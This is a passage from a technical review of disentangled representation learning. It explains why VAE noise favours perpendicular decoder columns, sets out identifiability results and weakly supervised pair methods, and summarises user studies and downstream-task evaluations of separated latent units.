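Rolínek and colleagues illustrate this with a decoder that turns two latent units, x and y, into three pixels: 4x + y, −3x + y and 5x − y. The columns are (4, −3, 5) and (1, 1, −1), with squared lengths 50 and 3. If the product of the standard deviations is k, the smallest extra error is 2√(50 · 3) k, or about 24.5k. After a 45° turn, the squared lengths are 30.5 and 22.5, and the smallest extra error rises to 52.4k. The original columns are not quite perpendicular, because their dot product is 4 − 3 − 5 = −4 rather than 0. A turn of about 5° in the right direction would make them perpendicular and lower the smallest extra error slightly, from 24.5k to about 23.2k.

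Near each image, the VAE thus resembles principal component analysis (PCA), which describes data by perpendicular directions, starting with the one along which the data vary most. Rolínek and colleagues proved only that the columns become perpendicular. For linear VAEs, Zietlow, Rolínek and Martius (2021) proved in *Demystifying Inductive Biases for β-VAE Based Architectures* that the units also line up with the principal components.

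The mechanism works only if the factors affect the image with different strengths. If pose and light produced perpendicular changes of equal size, every rotation of the code would give two perpendicular columns of that same size, and the noise would not make any rotation better than another.

Rolínek and colleagues tested the explanation by letting the encoder produce correlated noise, which removes the preference. The last column of the table below measures how far the decoder's columns are from perpendicular, and lower is better. A decoder with random weights scores 1.86.

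| Model, trained on dSprites | Disentanglement (of 1) | Distance from perpendicular |
|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | 0.33 | 0.76 |
| VAE | 0.21 | 1.08 |
| β-VAE with correlated noise | 0.12 | 1.73 |
| Autoencoder without noise | 0.09 | 1.62 |

With correlated noise, β-VAE does little better than an ordinary autoencoder. Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026), in *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, got a similar result by replacing the encoder's elliptical noise with noise of almost any shape. DCI disentanglement fell from 0.19 to 0.10 on dSprites and from 0.53 to 0.18 on the rendered 3D shapes. More flexible noise can match the independent prior more closely, so if independence separated the factors, the scores should have risen. This is strong evidence that the form of the noise produced much of the disentanglement that early papers credited to independence.

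### Removing the alignment

A VAE's units align with the main directions in which nearby images vary, so they match the true factors only if the factors also line up with those directions. Zietlow and colleagues suspected that the standard test images happen to have this alignment, and tried to remove it without changing the factors.

They first trained β-VAE several times on a dataset and kept the most disentangled and the most entangled runs. They then trained another network to compute a faint pattern from each image's true factors and add it to the image. The training adjusted the patterns to make the images easier to reconstruct from the entangled code and harder to reconstruct from the disentangled one. The patterns changed pixel values by at most 0.1 on dSprites and 0.175 on the 3D shapes. They then trained new models from scratch on the altered images and, as a control, on images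 with random noise of the same maximum size.

The table gives MIG scores averaged over ten seeds. SlowVAE and PCL (permutation contrastive learning) both use the order of images in time, but PCL is not a VAE.

| Method | dSprites: original | Altered | Random noise | 3D shapes: original | Altered | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.60 | 0.09 | 0.66 |
| FactorVAE | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.33 |
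| β-TCVAE | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.58 | 0.24 | 0.60 |
| SlowVAE | 0.39 | 0.27 | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.60 |
| PCL | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.40 |

On the 3D shapes, the patterns destroyed most of the disentanglement in all four VAEs, while random noise did not reduce it. β-VAE's score fell almost to 0.06, the score of an ordinary autoencoder. The dSprites results are less clear, since random noise also lowered some scores, and FactorVAE did worse with the noise than with the patterns. Zietlow and colleagues explain that the noise hides minor factors such as orientation. Changing the regularization strength mostly failed to restore the scores on the altered 3D shapes.

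PCL scores about as well on the altered images as on the originals, so the altered images still contain enough information to recover the factors. The drop in SlowVAE's scores is more worrying, because SlowVAE has an identifiability proof. Its good scores on the original images apparently depended more on the convenient variance of those images than on the property that the proof relies on.

Such faint patterns matter so much because a VAE's noise is small, and the effect of small noise depends on how steeply the image changes with each factor. A faint pattern can still be steep. For example, 0.1 sin(50p) never exceeds 0.1, but its slope with respect to p reaches 5.

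The patterns were designed to make the method fail, so the experiment does not show how often ordinary photographs would do the same. Zietlow and colleagues leave open whether real data have the structure that helps the method on the test sets. Until someone settles this, a good score on rendered shapes is weak evidence that the same method will give interpretable units on a company's own images.

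### Factors with perpendicular effects

A VAE favors perpendicular effects as a by-product of its noise. One can instead assume that the true factors have such effects and prove what follows. Buchholz and colleagues proved identifiability for mixing functions that preserve all angles locally. For the much larger class in which the factors merely have perpendicular effects, they proved only a weaker, local form of identifiability.

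Simon and colleagues proved the full guarantee for this larger class in 2026, under an extra condition. Let f be the function that turns the factors z into an image. They require f to be invertible and very smooth, and they make two further assumptions about it.

- **Perpendicular effects.** For every pair of factors, the pixel changes satisfy ∂f/∂zᵢ · ∂f/∂zⱼ = 0 in every scene.
- **No purely joint variation.** Any interaction between factors already shows up when they vary one at a time.

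They then also need to assume either that the factors are independent and at most one of them is normally distributed, or that every combination of values within some bounded range can occur. The second assumption allows the factors to be correlated. Under either assumption, only the order of the factors and the scale of each remain unknown.

Simon and colleagues' example of a ball on a rectangular field shows why the assumption about values is needed. The ball's position can be described by its distances from two adjacent sides, or by its distance and direction from one corner. In either description, changing one number moves the ball perpendicular to the way changing the other does. Every combination of the two side distances is a point on the field, but the greatest possible distance from the corner depends on the direction, so only the first description satisfies the assumption.

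With two factors, the proof runs roughly as follows. Suppose two models fit the data and meet the assumptions. After rescaling, the possible scenes fill a square in each model, with one factor along each side. Each scene has a place in both squares, so a smooth map connects them, and it must send edges to edges and corners to corners. Because the factors have perpendicular effects, near any point this map only stretches along the axes, rotates, and stretches along the axes again. On an edge, the rotation cannot mix the factors, because movement along an edge must remain movement along an edge. So near a corner, the rotation stays constant as either factor varies alone. The ban on purely joint variation makes it constant in every other direction too, and the smoothness of the functions extends this to the whole square. Each factor in one model therefore depends on just one factor in the other.

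The result relies heavily on the joint-variation condition, which rules out by assumption any rival model whose rotation is constant along both edges at a corner but changes inside the square. The condition is hard to check because it concerns how pairs of candidate models relate to each other. Simon and colleagues defend it as part of what a factor is, because an effect that appeared only when two factors changed together would belong to neither.

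For their main experiment, they generated 10,000 points at a time from three, six or nine factors, either independent or dependent, and mixed them with functions that have perpendicular effects. They then fitted normalizing flows, which are invertible networks that can calculate the exact probability of each data point. Half of the 720 models had an extra penalty,

Σⱼ log ‖cⱼ‖ − log |det J|,

where J is the Jacobian of the function from factors to data, cⱼ is its jth column, and |det J| is the volume that the columns span. The penalty is zero only when the columns are perpendicular. It compares column lengths with volume, which is the same comparison that determines how much error the noise adds in a VAE.

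All the models fitted the data about equally well. Those without the penalty consistently failed to recover the factors, while those with it often recovered them almost perfectly, even when the factors were dependent. Results were worse with nine factors, partly because training sometimes folded the space of codes over itself. This confirms that the theorem can work in practice when its assumptions hold, but the experimenters built the data to satisfy those assumptions. The method also needs the full Jacobian at every training step, which Simon and colleagues say takes too much computation for images.

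### Factors with different footprints

Zheng, Klindt and colleagues (2026), in *DSReg*, start from a code that is already correct except for an unknown rotation. Such a code can come from a joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, a network that learns by predicting the code of one observation from the code of a related one, without a decoder. For a version called LeJEPA, an earlier theorem covers a world whose factors are independent, normal and change gradually by the rule

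z⁺ = ρz + √(1 − ρ²) η,

where z⁺ is the next state, ρ is between 0 and 1, and η is fresh normal noise. At the training optimum, the code is Qz for some unknown rotation or reflection Q. That leaves exactly the problem of the 45° turn, and no measurement of how the codes are distributed can solve it.

DSReg instead uses the set of observed variables that depend on each factor, which Zheng and colleagues call the factor's footprint. In an image, the footprint contains every pixel that the factor changes in at least some scenes. They prove that the true factors are recoverable, up to order and sign, if no two footprints are identical and effects do not systematically cancel. The method searches for the rotation whose units have the fewest dependencies in total.

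Suppose pose affects pixels 1 to 3 and light affects pixels 1 to 5. The true code has 3 + 5 = 8 dependencies. Rotating this code by 45° makes both units affect all five pixels, which gives 10 dependencies, so choosing the code with fewer dependencies selects the true one. If pose and light affected the same five pixels, both codes would have 10 dependencies, and we could not distinguish them by counting.

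The argument would also fail if the effects of different factors cancelled out. For example, if a pixel depended only on the difference between pose and light, a unit that stored their sum would not affect that pixel, so mixing the factors could remove a dependency.

Footprints may overlap or even be nested, as in the example. Earlier proofs based on sparse dependencies did not allow this, but it matters for illumination because a lamp can affect the whole picture while other factors affect only parts of it.

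To apply the idea, Zheng and colleagues estimate how each observed variable depends on the code near sampled data points. These estimates are rarely exactly zero, so the method minimizes the sum of their absolute values instead of the number of nonzero estimates.

- **Synthetic data.** Recovery was nearly perfect when footprints differed, even if only by one observed variable. When two footprints were identical, DSReg could not separate those two factors but still separated the pair from the rest.
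- **Encoders trained on rendered scenes.** DSReg did as well as a rotation fitted with the true labels. Ordinary PCA and linear ICA left the factors mixed.
- **Standard test images.** DSReg nearly reached the maximum score on a version of the 3D shapes with normally distributed factors. On dSprites it beat β-VAE and β-TCVAE, but the starting code was only partly correct up to rotation, and this limited the result.

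DSReg only rotates the code, so it loses no information, and it works on networks that are already trained. That makes it attractive for checking existing systems. However, all of the test data were simulated or rendered. LeJEPA's training also pairs each observation with the next one, which provides more information than the separate images in the impossibility theorem.

### Why these proofs do not refute the theorem

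The impossibility theorem for unsupervised disentanglement is about arbitrary worlds, and each of the positive results holds only in worlds that meet its assumptions. The positive results therefore don't contradict the theorem, though Simon and colleagues present theirs as a challenge to the view that unsupervised disentanglement is impossible.

| Result | Assumptions about the factors | Assumptions about their effects |
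|---|---|---|
| Linear ICA | independent; at most one normal | weighted sums |
| Simon and colleagues, independent factors | independent; at most one normal | perpendicular; no purely joint variation |
| Simon and colleagues, dependent factors | every combination occurs within a bounded range | perpendicular; no purely joint variation |
| Zheng and colleagues | independent and normal; code known up to rotation | different footprints; no cancellation |

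The 45° turn shows how an assumption can rule out a rival solution. If pose and light have perpendicular columns c₁ and c₂, the turned code has columns (c₁ + c₂)/√2 and (c₂ − c₁)/√2. Their dot product is (‖c₂‖² − ‖c₁‖²)/2, which is zero only if pose and light change the image equally strongly. Otherwise, the turned code still fits the data equally well, as the theorem requires, but the assumption of perpendicular effects rules it out.

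### Do pose and lighting meet the assumptions?

Turning a head and moving a lamp both change most of the pixels in a face, but their effects could still be perpendicular. For example, the changes (2, −1, 1) and (1, 1, −1) both affect all three pixels, but their pixel-by-pixel products add up to 2 − 1 − 1 = 0. For the head and lamp, the products would have to cancel like this across the whole face, in every scene.

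Symmetry gives a partial answer, though this is an inference rather than a published result. When a symmetric face looks straight ahead with the lamp directly in front of it, moving the lamp sideways has opposite effects on the two halves of the face, while nodding has the same effect on both. The products of these effects at matching points on the left and right cancel, so nodding and lamp direction are perpendicular in this scene. But turning the head sideways also has opposite effects on the two halves, so its products with the lamp's effects have the same sign at matching points and add up instead. Turning and lamp direction could then be perpendicular only by coincidence, and the coincidence would have to hold at every other angle as well. Anyone with a renderer can measure this by changing each angle slightly on its own, multiplying the two difference images pixel by pixel, and summing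 the products.

Simon and colleagues treat perpendicular effects as the definition of a factor, not as a property to verify in each dataset. On that view, if the effects of head angle and lamp angle are not perpendicular, the angles are not separate factors. This keeps the theory consistent but does not help an inspector who needs to read the head angle.

The assumption that all combinations occur is easier to meet. A renderer can produce every pairing of head and lamp angles, and photographs may cover most of them. But the assumption also requires each factor to have a range with two ends, as when a head turns from one profile to the other, which excludes a chair that turns through a full circle.

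The background affects whether DSReg can use raw pixels to separate the head's angle from the lamp's. If the background is plain black, any pixel that the head can cover depends on both angles, and any other pixel depends on neither. The two footprints are then identical, so DSReg cannot separate the factors. If the lamp also lights a wall behind the head, it changes pixels that the head and its shadow never reach, so the footprints differ. By this criterion, a driver-monitoring camera that shows part of the cabin would be a better source of data than one cropped tightly to the face.

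## What grouped and paired examples add

The impossibility theorem applies to training on separate images, with no information about how they are related. DC-IGN was trained with more information, because only one factor varied within each batch and the training procedure used the identity of that factor. Shu, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees*, worked out what this kind of information can guarantee.

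### Consistency and restrictiveness

Shu and colleagues split disentanglement into two properties. For a latent unit meant to represent pose, they are:

- **Consistency.** While the pose unit keeps its value, the pose in the decoded picture stays the same, whatever the other units do.
- **Restrictiveness.** Changing the pose unit changes nothing in the picture except the pose.

Consistency and restrictiveness can also be defined for the encoder. If the encoder is consistent for pose, the pose unit has the same value for all images with the same pose. If it is restrictive, every other unit stays the same when only the head's pose changes.

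A code can be restrictive or consistent without being both. Suppose unit 1 is meant for the pose p but stores p + l, while unit 2 stores the light direction l. Raising unit 1 by ten degrees with unit 2 held fixed turns the head by ten degrees and leaves the light alone, so unit 1 is restrictive, as image editing requires. But it isn't consistent, as reading a unit requires, because moving the light also changes its value. A traversal of unit 1 would show only the head turning, yet the pose couldn't be read from that unit alone.

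Different kinds of information secure different properties:

| Information about pose | Property secured for the pose unit |
|---|---|
| Share pairs: two images with the same pose, everything else drawn afresh | consistency |
| Change pairs: two images that differ only in pose | restrictiveness |
| Rank pairs: two images, and which head is turned further | consistency |
| Labels: the pose of each image | consistency |

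Shu and colleagues use the term "match pairing" for learning from share pairs or change pairs. Like DC-IGN's batches, these pairs need no labels for the pose itself.

Even exact labels for one factor do not guarantee restrictiveness. Shu and colleagues prove this with a counterexample, which can be pictured as a chair on a round rug. The chair can face any direction and stand anywhere on the rug with equal probability. In a rival model, raising the direction unit by 30° turns the chair and also swings it 30° around the center of the rug. The chairs are still spread evenly over the rug, so the rival generates the same images with the same direction labels, and the same share pairs. Only change pairs rule out the rival, because in those pairs the real chair turns without moving across the rug.

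If either property holds for every factor, so does the other. For example, if each of the other units changes only its own factor, none of them can alter the pose, so the pose unit must be consistent. Change pairs for every factor therefore guarantee full disentanglement, as do share pairs for every factor. This argument requires that any scene can be reached from any other by changing one factor at a time, without passing through scenes that never occur in the data.

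To test the theory, Shu and colleagues trained 864 generative adversarial networks on rendered 3D shapes, giving each network information about particular factors. The results mostly agreed with the predictions. Consistency and restrictiveness also usually rose together, even when the training guaranteed only one. The networks' inductive biases must have supplied the other, which may explain why earlier researchers believed that labels or share pairs for one factor were enough to disentangle it.

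### What this means for DC-IGN

Any two images from one of DC-IGN's azimuth batches form a change pair for azimuth. The elevation and light batches work the same way, and the intrinsic batches provide change pairs for the 197 intrinsic units as a group. Together, the batches cover all four parts of the code, which is enough to separate the parts from one another but does not guarantee that the intrinsic units will be separated from each other.

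This conclusion about the data also applies to DC-IGN. A decoder whose units store rotated mixtures of pose and light can draw single faces perfectly. But if it varies one unit to produce a batch, pose and light change together, which doesn't happen in any of DC-IGN's batches.

The theorem's guarantee about the trained network does not apply to DC-IGN. The theorem covers models whose generated pairs have exactly the same distribution as the real pairs. DC-IGN minimizes reconstruction error on clamped codes and replaces some gradients with small ones that move the codes toward the batch average, so the theorem does not determine which solution its training reaches. The theorem also assumes that an image reveals every factor exactly, which is false when a view of a chair hides its arms.

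A more direct argument is possible, although it is an inference and not a published result. If DC-IGN's pull brought every inactive unit exactly to its batch average in every kind of batch, turning the head would change only the azimuth unit, which is restrictiveness for the encoder. With accurate reconstruction, to rule out units that never change at all, this would separate the four parts. Whether DC-IGN came close is then a matter of measurement, and Shu and colleagues provide a suitable score. For the consistency of unit zᵢ, it is

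1 − (average of (zᵢ − zᵢ′)² over share pairs) / (average of (zᵢ − zᵢ′)² over random pairs),

where zᵢ and zᵢ′ are the unit's values for the two images. A unit that stores only pose scores 1. A unit that stores the sum of pose and light scores 0.5 if the two are independent and vary equally. The restrictiveness score applies the same formula to all the other units, over change pairs. Kulkarni and colleagues could have computed both with their renderer, and this would have supplied the missing evidence about how far each unit follows the wrong factors.

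### Pairs with unknown changes

Two video frames taken moments apart usually differ in only a few factors, but nobody has recorded which ones. Locatello, Poole and colleagues (2020), in *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, proved that such pairs can be enough to recover the factors. Their theorem assumes independent, continuous factors and a smooth, invertible map from factors to images. It also assumes that the number of changed factors, k, is known and the same for every pair. Under these assumptions, every model that matches the distribution of pairs recovers the factors, up to their order and a rescaling of each.

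The theorem also requires that comparing pairs can separate each factor from the others. If one pair shares pose and light and another shares pose and expression, comparing them singles out pose, the only factor shared in both pairs. If pose and light always changed together or stayed fixed together, no comparison could separate them, and the guarantee would fail.

The practical algorithm, Ada-GVAE, does not need to know k. For each pair of images, it takes five steps:

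1. Encode both images, which gives each latent unit a mean and a variance for each image.
2. For each unit i, compute δᵢ, the KL divergence between its two distributions.
3. Set a threshold halfway between the largest and smallest δᵢ.
4. Treat every unit below the threshold as shared, and replace its two means with their average and its two variances with theirs. Leave the other units alone.
5. Decode both images and apply the β-VAE loss to each.

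In this invented example, every standard deviation is 0.1, so δᵢ is the squared difference between the means divided by 0.02.

| Unit | Mean, image 1 | Mean, image 2 | δᵢ | Means passed on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pose | 0.50 | 1.50 | 50 | 0.50 and 1.50 |
| Light | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.225 for both |
| Expression | −1.00 | −0.90 | 0.5 | −0.95 for both |

The threshold is about 25, so only pose keeps separate values. This is essentially DC-IGN's clamping with a batch of two, except that the algorithm has to infer which units are active. Once the encoder is disentangled, the rule always finds the right number of changes if one factor changes, but it can fail if more do, although Locatello and colleagues remark that it always succeeds. If the lamp had also moved and its unit had a δᵢ of 20, the rule would have averaged that unit's two values and lost a real change.

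Locatello and colleagues trained 6,000 models on pairs and compared them with 9,000 unsupervised models, using five datasets. The table shows median scores out of 1 when the number of changed factors varied at random. The unsupervised figure is the best median among six methods, chosen separately for each score.

| Dataset | DCI: unsupervised | DCI: Ada-GVAE | MIG: unsupervised | MIG: Ada-GVAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
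| dSprites | 0.30 | 0.48 | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| Cars | 0.28 | 0.54 | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| 3D shapes | 0.71 | 0.95 | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| Toys | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| Robot arm (photographs) | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.28 |

The gains are large on the 3D shapes but very small on the toys, and on the robot arm they depend on which score is used. Locatello and colleagues note that VAEs struggle to reconstruct the toy and robot arm images, whose objects are too detailed or too small. The best value of β was usually 1, the ordinary VAE setting, which suggests that the gains came mostly from the pairs and that constraining the code more strongly added little.

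Locatello and colleagues could also select good runs without labels. They picked the runs with the lowest reconstruction error on pairs, and these were competitive with unsupervised runs picked using the true factors. Reconstruction error is a better guide here than for an ordinary VAE, probably because averaging a unit that mixes a changed factor with an unchanged one destroys information the decoder needs.

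The method worked best when only one factor changed per pair and became more like β-VAE as more factors changed. Labeling the changed factor generally helped a related method if no other factor had changed, but did considerable harm if others had. DC-IGN's light unit could be harmed in the same way if people blinked or smiled in a batch where only the light was supposed to change.

### Separating factors by what actions reveal

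An agent that can act on a scene can make its own pairs. If a robot moves one joint and keeps the rest still, the images before and after form a change pair for that joint. In most work on learning from actions, an action likewise alters a hidden factor, and the network ties a unit to what the agent can change.

In *Disentanglement by means of action-induced representations* (2026), Muñoz-Gil, Nautrup and colleagues study experiments that leave the factors unchanged. For example, weighing an object does not alter its mass or electric charge. The measured weight depends only on the mass, while the force on the object in a known electric field depends only on the charge. Training a network to predict both results therefore favors representing mass and charge separately.

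VAIR has two encoders. One receives an observation of the object and outputs the mean of each latent unit. The other receives only the action and outputs the variances, which determine how much noise each unit gets. The decoder receives the noisy code and the action, and predicts the outcome. Because the KL term penalizes precise units, training tends to fill a unit with noise whenever it is not needed to predict that action's outcome.

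The accompanying theorem applies to minimal representations, which have no redundant units and use only what each action requires. In these representations, the factors needed by every action in a set are separated from all the others. If the available experiments are weighing, measuring the electric force, and doing both, mass and charge each get their own unit. If the only options are weighing and doing both, mass is still separate, but the other unit may store the sum of mass and charge. Muñoz-Gil and colleagues offer no proof that VAIR's training finds a minimal representation, only an informal argument and experiments.

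In an abstract test with four factors, two actions shared only one factor. VAIR isolated that factor almost completely across 20 runs, while four other VAE variants did clearly worse. VAIR left some of the other factors mixed, as the theorem allows.

A simulated physics experiment shows how the available actions determine what a unit represents. One action was a collision, whose outcome depends on the object's mass m. The other switched on an electric field, in which the object's path depends on the ratio of charge to mass, q/m. VAIR learned one unit for m and one for q/m, and none for the charge q. When the researchers added a strong magnetic field that neither action controlled, both outcomes depended on mass and charge, and both units mixed the two. A unit learned this way represents whatever the experiments can distinguish, which may not be the quantity a person has in mind.

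Swarnali, Zhang and Hossain (2025), in *Learning Group Actions In Disentangled Latent Image Representations*, use actions that alter the image. Their network receives an image, a rotated copy and the rotation itself, and learns a mask that divides the code into units that rotation changes and units that it doesn't. They count the split as successful if the units that change predict an image's class almost as well as the whole code does. But rotating a handwritten digit doesn't change which digit it is, so units that pass this test encode more than the angle. They may be useful for rotating images, but they can't be interpreted as pose units.

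### Correlated attributes

Shu and colleagues' definitions allow factors to depend on each other, whereas many methods push the units toward independence. When attributes are correlated, making the units independent conflicts with having each unit copy one attribute. If one unit copies height and another copies foot length, the units are as correlated as height and foot length are. Similarly, Träuble and colleagues proved that if the true factors are correlated, a model with an independent prior can match the data perfectly only if its code is entangled.

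Łazęcka and Szczurek (2026), in *The Trade-off Between Covariate Dependence and Latent Structure in Representation Learning*, calculated this trade-off for codes whose units can be recombined through weighted sums. They measure alignment by the correlation between each unit and its own attribute, so their method needs labels for every attribute. The table applies their formulas to a code that contains height and foot length exactly, assuming a correlation of 0.8 between the two.

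| Requirement | Unit and its own attribute | Unit and the other attribute | Between the units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest alignment | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Uncorrelated units | 0.89 | 0.45 | 0 |
| No correlation with the other attribute | 0.6 | 0 | −0.8 |

Łazęcka and Szczurek prove that the order in the first column always holds, with ties possible, and that a range of compromises lies between the top two rows. In this example, the trade-off disappears only if the attributes are uncorrelated. They found the same order when they rearranged the codes of three pretrained image networks, CLIP, DINOv2 and ViT, using 2,000 images and 20 animal labels. In simulations, DCI disentanglement scores were higher for the aligned codes, while SAP scores were higher for the uncorrelated ones.

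The aligned code in the top row is the right choice for reading units. In *Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors of Variation*, Almudévar and Ortega (2024) point out that a unit that stores only "yellow" still makes a banana more likely than a strawberry. They therefore require that a unit add no information about other factors once its own factor is known. The top row meets this requirement, because someone who already knows a person's height learns nothing more from the height unit. The bottom row fails it, even though its units have zero correlation. Its height unit stores height minus 0.8 times foot length (with both standardized), so anyone who knows the height can work out the foot length from it. Judging by consistency leads to the same conclusion, because this unit changes when foot length changes at a fixed height.

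Even when a code is perfectly readable, a safety inspector who confirms that a system doesn't use one unit can't conclude that its decisions are unrelated to the attribute that unit represents. For example, a system that puts zero weight on the foot-length unit can still estimate foot length from the height unit.

### Who can supply the pairs

A renderer can easily supply all these kinds of pairs, and some cameras provide change pairs without manual labeling. *Challenges in Disentangling Independent Factors of Variation* (2017) gives the example of a stereo camera, whose two images differ in viewpoint. Video supplies pairs with unknown changes. Träuble and colleagues report that such pairs can also be used to separate factors that are correlated in the training data.

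Pairs with unknown changes save labor during training, but the resulting units are unlabeled. DC-IGN's light unit has a known role from the start, whereas someone has to examine Ada-GVAE's units to find out which one, if any, tracks light.

For many attributes of people, nobody can make the pairs. Träuble and colleagues point out that it may be impossible to intervene on a person's sex or race, which are often the attributes that fairness checks examine. Editing a photograph could be a substitute, but the result would depend on whether the editing tool changes anything else.

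Text poses a further problem because its attributes have no agreed boundaries. Two sentences that differ only in politeness must use different words, and the polite one is often longer. Whoever writes the pair has to decide whether length is part of politeness or a separate factor, and a unit trained on many such pairs will reflect that decision.

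## Whether separated units help people and later tasks

Researchers have tested whether people find separated units easier to understand and whether another network learns better from them, mostly on the same small image sets. These questions need their own tests because disentanglement scores measure only how closely units follow factors, and the proofs establish only when data can determine those factors.

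### Matching a target with sliders

In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction*, Ross, Chen and colleagues (2021) had people adjust the latent units of a trained decoder to reproduce a target image. The screen showed the target, the decoder's current image, and a slider for each unit (or buttons, if a unit had only a few possible values). Moving a slider redrew the image at once, and a percentage showed how well it matched the target. Participants had to reach a 90% match, or 75% for handwritten digits. They could skip a target after trying for 30 seconds, or 45 for digits. Someone who knows what each slider does can set it directly instead of experimenting.

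The participants were paid online workers. One group of 15 worked with dSprites, and another with graphs of a straight line added to a sine wave. Everyone in these groups tried an ordinary autoencoder, a VAE and a model whose units were the true factors. For the digits, whose true factors are unknown, a separate group of 15 people tried each model.

| Images | Model | DCI disentanglement | Targets matched |
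|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | Autoencoder | 0.14 | 15% |
| | VAE | 0.40 | 51% |
| | True factors | 1.00 | 75% |
| Line and sine graphs | Autoencoder | 0.21 | 34% |
| | VAE | 0.40 | 63% |
| | True factors | 1.00 | 83% |
| Digits | Autoencoder | unknown | 38% |
| | VAE | unknown | 40% |
| | InfoGAN | unknown | 51% |
| | β-TCVAE | unknown | 62% |
| | β-TCVAE trained with digit labels | unknown | 73% |

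On the first two datasets, people did much better with the true factors than with the autoencoder, a statistically strong difference. The digit results are less certain. Ross and colleagues ran 435 tests, so they set a strict threshold of p = 0.00011, and the gap between 38% and 73% did not meet it (p = 0.0006). The difference in how far people were from the target throughout the attempt did meet it. The best digit model was also trained with labels, which gave participants a button for choosing the digit.

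The digit study may also understate the autoencoder's difficulty, because Ross and colleagues excluded anyone who matched none of the seven targets. In versions with ten sliders, this left 88% of the people who used the labeled model but only 42% of those who used the autoencoder, so the autoencoder's score comes from its more successful users.

A model could also be easier to use because it can draw fewer images, so random adjustments reach the target sooner. β-TCVAE had the highest reconstruction error on digits, which fits this explanation. But the version with labels reconstructed digits more accurately and still did better, and the true-factor model for the graphs can draw every graph exactly. Ross and colleagues concede that a smaller range of images may help, but it cannot explain the whole pattern.

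People can match a target without understanding the units. Ten students thought aloud while working on the digits, and those who could not make sense of the sliders nudged them one by one while watching the percentage. The students could also name the sliders. For one β-TCVAE unit, they wrote "thickness", "closedness", "0-1" and "2-0", which suggests the unit mixed stroke width with digit identity. They agreed more often on names for the units of the model trained with labels.

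Ross and colleagues also ran a test closer to reading a unit. Participants used example images to guess whether one unit's value was low, medium or high in a new image. On the graphs, they were right 81% of the time for the autoencoder and 65% for the true factors. They matched pictures by eye without working out what the unit meant. They scored close to chance on questions about angles, because the lowest and highest values of an angle look the same.

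The study therefore gives good evidence that separated units make better controls, but weak evidence that people can read them more accurately. It does not test the encoder, which a safety inspector would rely on. It also used at most about ten controls at a time, and Ross and colleagues suspect that people could not hold the meanings of 100 units in mind.

More recent user studies mainly collect opinions. In *LatentGandr* (2026), several participants found an image generator's sliders harder to interpret when one slider changed multiple features, which is a failure of modularity. *Conceptualizing Embeddings* (2026) separates concepts in models that handle images and text. It reports three user studies with 21 to 23 participants each. In one, participants compared two lists of five concepts describing the same image and rated which they preferred. Such ratings can show which explanation people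 prefer, but people can prefer one that misdescribes the model.

### Puzzles with few examples

In their study of 12,000 models, Locatello and colleagues found no reliable link between disentanglement and the number of labels a simple classifier needs. *Are Disentangled Representations Helpful for Abstract Visual Reasoning?* (2019), by van Steenkiste, Schmidhuber and colleagues, reported a more encouraging result on a harder task, using puzzles like those in some IQ tests. Each puzzle is a 3 × 3 grid of images with the last image missing and six possible answers. In every row, one to three factors, such as wall color or object shape, stay constant. The solver has to work out from the two complete rows which factors these are, then choose the answer that keeps them constant in the third.

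The researchers trained 360 encoders on single images from modified dSprites and the 3D shapes, using the β-VAE, FactorVAE, β-TCVAE and DIP-VAE methods. They then froze each encoder and trained ten reasoning networks on its codes, 3,600 in all. These networks compare the panels in pairs and score each possible answer.

Networks that used more disentangled codes learned faster. Through the first 20,000 training steps, the BetaVAE and FactorVAE scores correlated strongly with accuracy on the puzzles, while MIG and SAP correlated only weakly. By 100,000 steps the advantage had mostly disappeared, and reconstruction error predicted accuracy better than these scores did. Locatello and colleagues repeated the test on the 3D shapes with Ada-GVAE, which learns from pairs of images, and also found a benefit only early in training.

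"Few examples" is relative here, since each step used 32 new puzzles and 20,000 steps therefore used 640,000. The result is about how fast a model learns when examples are unlimited. It does not show that a separated code would help someone who has only a few hundred.

### Separation or easily available information

A code that scores well on disentanglement may also contain more information about the factors, or store it in a more convenient form. In *Revisiting Disentanglement in Downstream Tasks* (2024), Nai, Wen and colleagues tested whether either difference explains the benefit. They trained 360 VAEs of the same kinds and 360 encoders with BYOL, a method that gives two altered copies of an image similar codes and does nothing to separate factors. They then fed each encoder's codes to ten reasoning networks, five of the original type and five transformers, the design behind most language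 models.

The best BYOL codes did at least as well on the puzzles as the best VAE codes despite being less disentangled, so a separated code is not necessary for these puzzles. On the dSprites puzzles with transformers, the BYOL codes reached 78.1% accuracy and the VAE codes 66.4%, with disentanglement scores of 0.13 and 0.29. On the 3D shapes, the BYOL codes reached 88.0% and the VAE codes 87.0%, with disentanglement scores of 0.12 and 0.68.

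Nai and colleagues then measured informativeness, their term for how accurately a linear classifier can recover the factors from the whole code. They also adjusted each disentanglement score by subtracting the average score of the five codes closest in informativeness. The table gives rank correlations with puzzle accuracy for the VAEs on the 3D shapes, using the original type of reasoning network.

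| Measure of the code | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps | 1,000 steps, adjusted | 10,000 steps, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informativeness | 0.57 | 0.86 | – | – |
| FactorVAE score | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| DCI disentanglement | 0.34 | 0.13 | 0.19 | −0.08 |
| MIG | 0.36 | 0.00 | 0.28 | −0.09 |

Among similarly informative codes, separation helped a little at the start of training and hardly at all later. But if separating the factors is what makes them easy for a linear classifier to recover, comparing only codes that are equally easy to read would hide some of the benefit. The BYOL results do not have this problem, since a linear classifier could read those codes easily even though they were not separated.

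This finding concerns performance and does not weaken the case for interpretability. Separation probably mattered much more in Ross and colleagues' study because a person moving one slider at a time cannot recover pose and light from units that store their sum and difference, whereas a reasoning network easily can.

### Combinations missing from training

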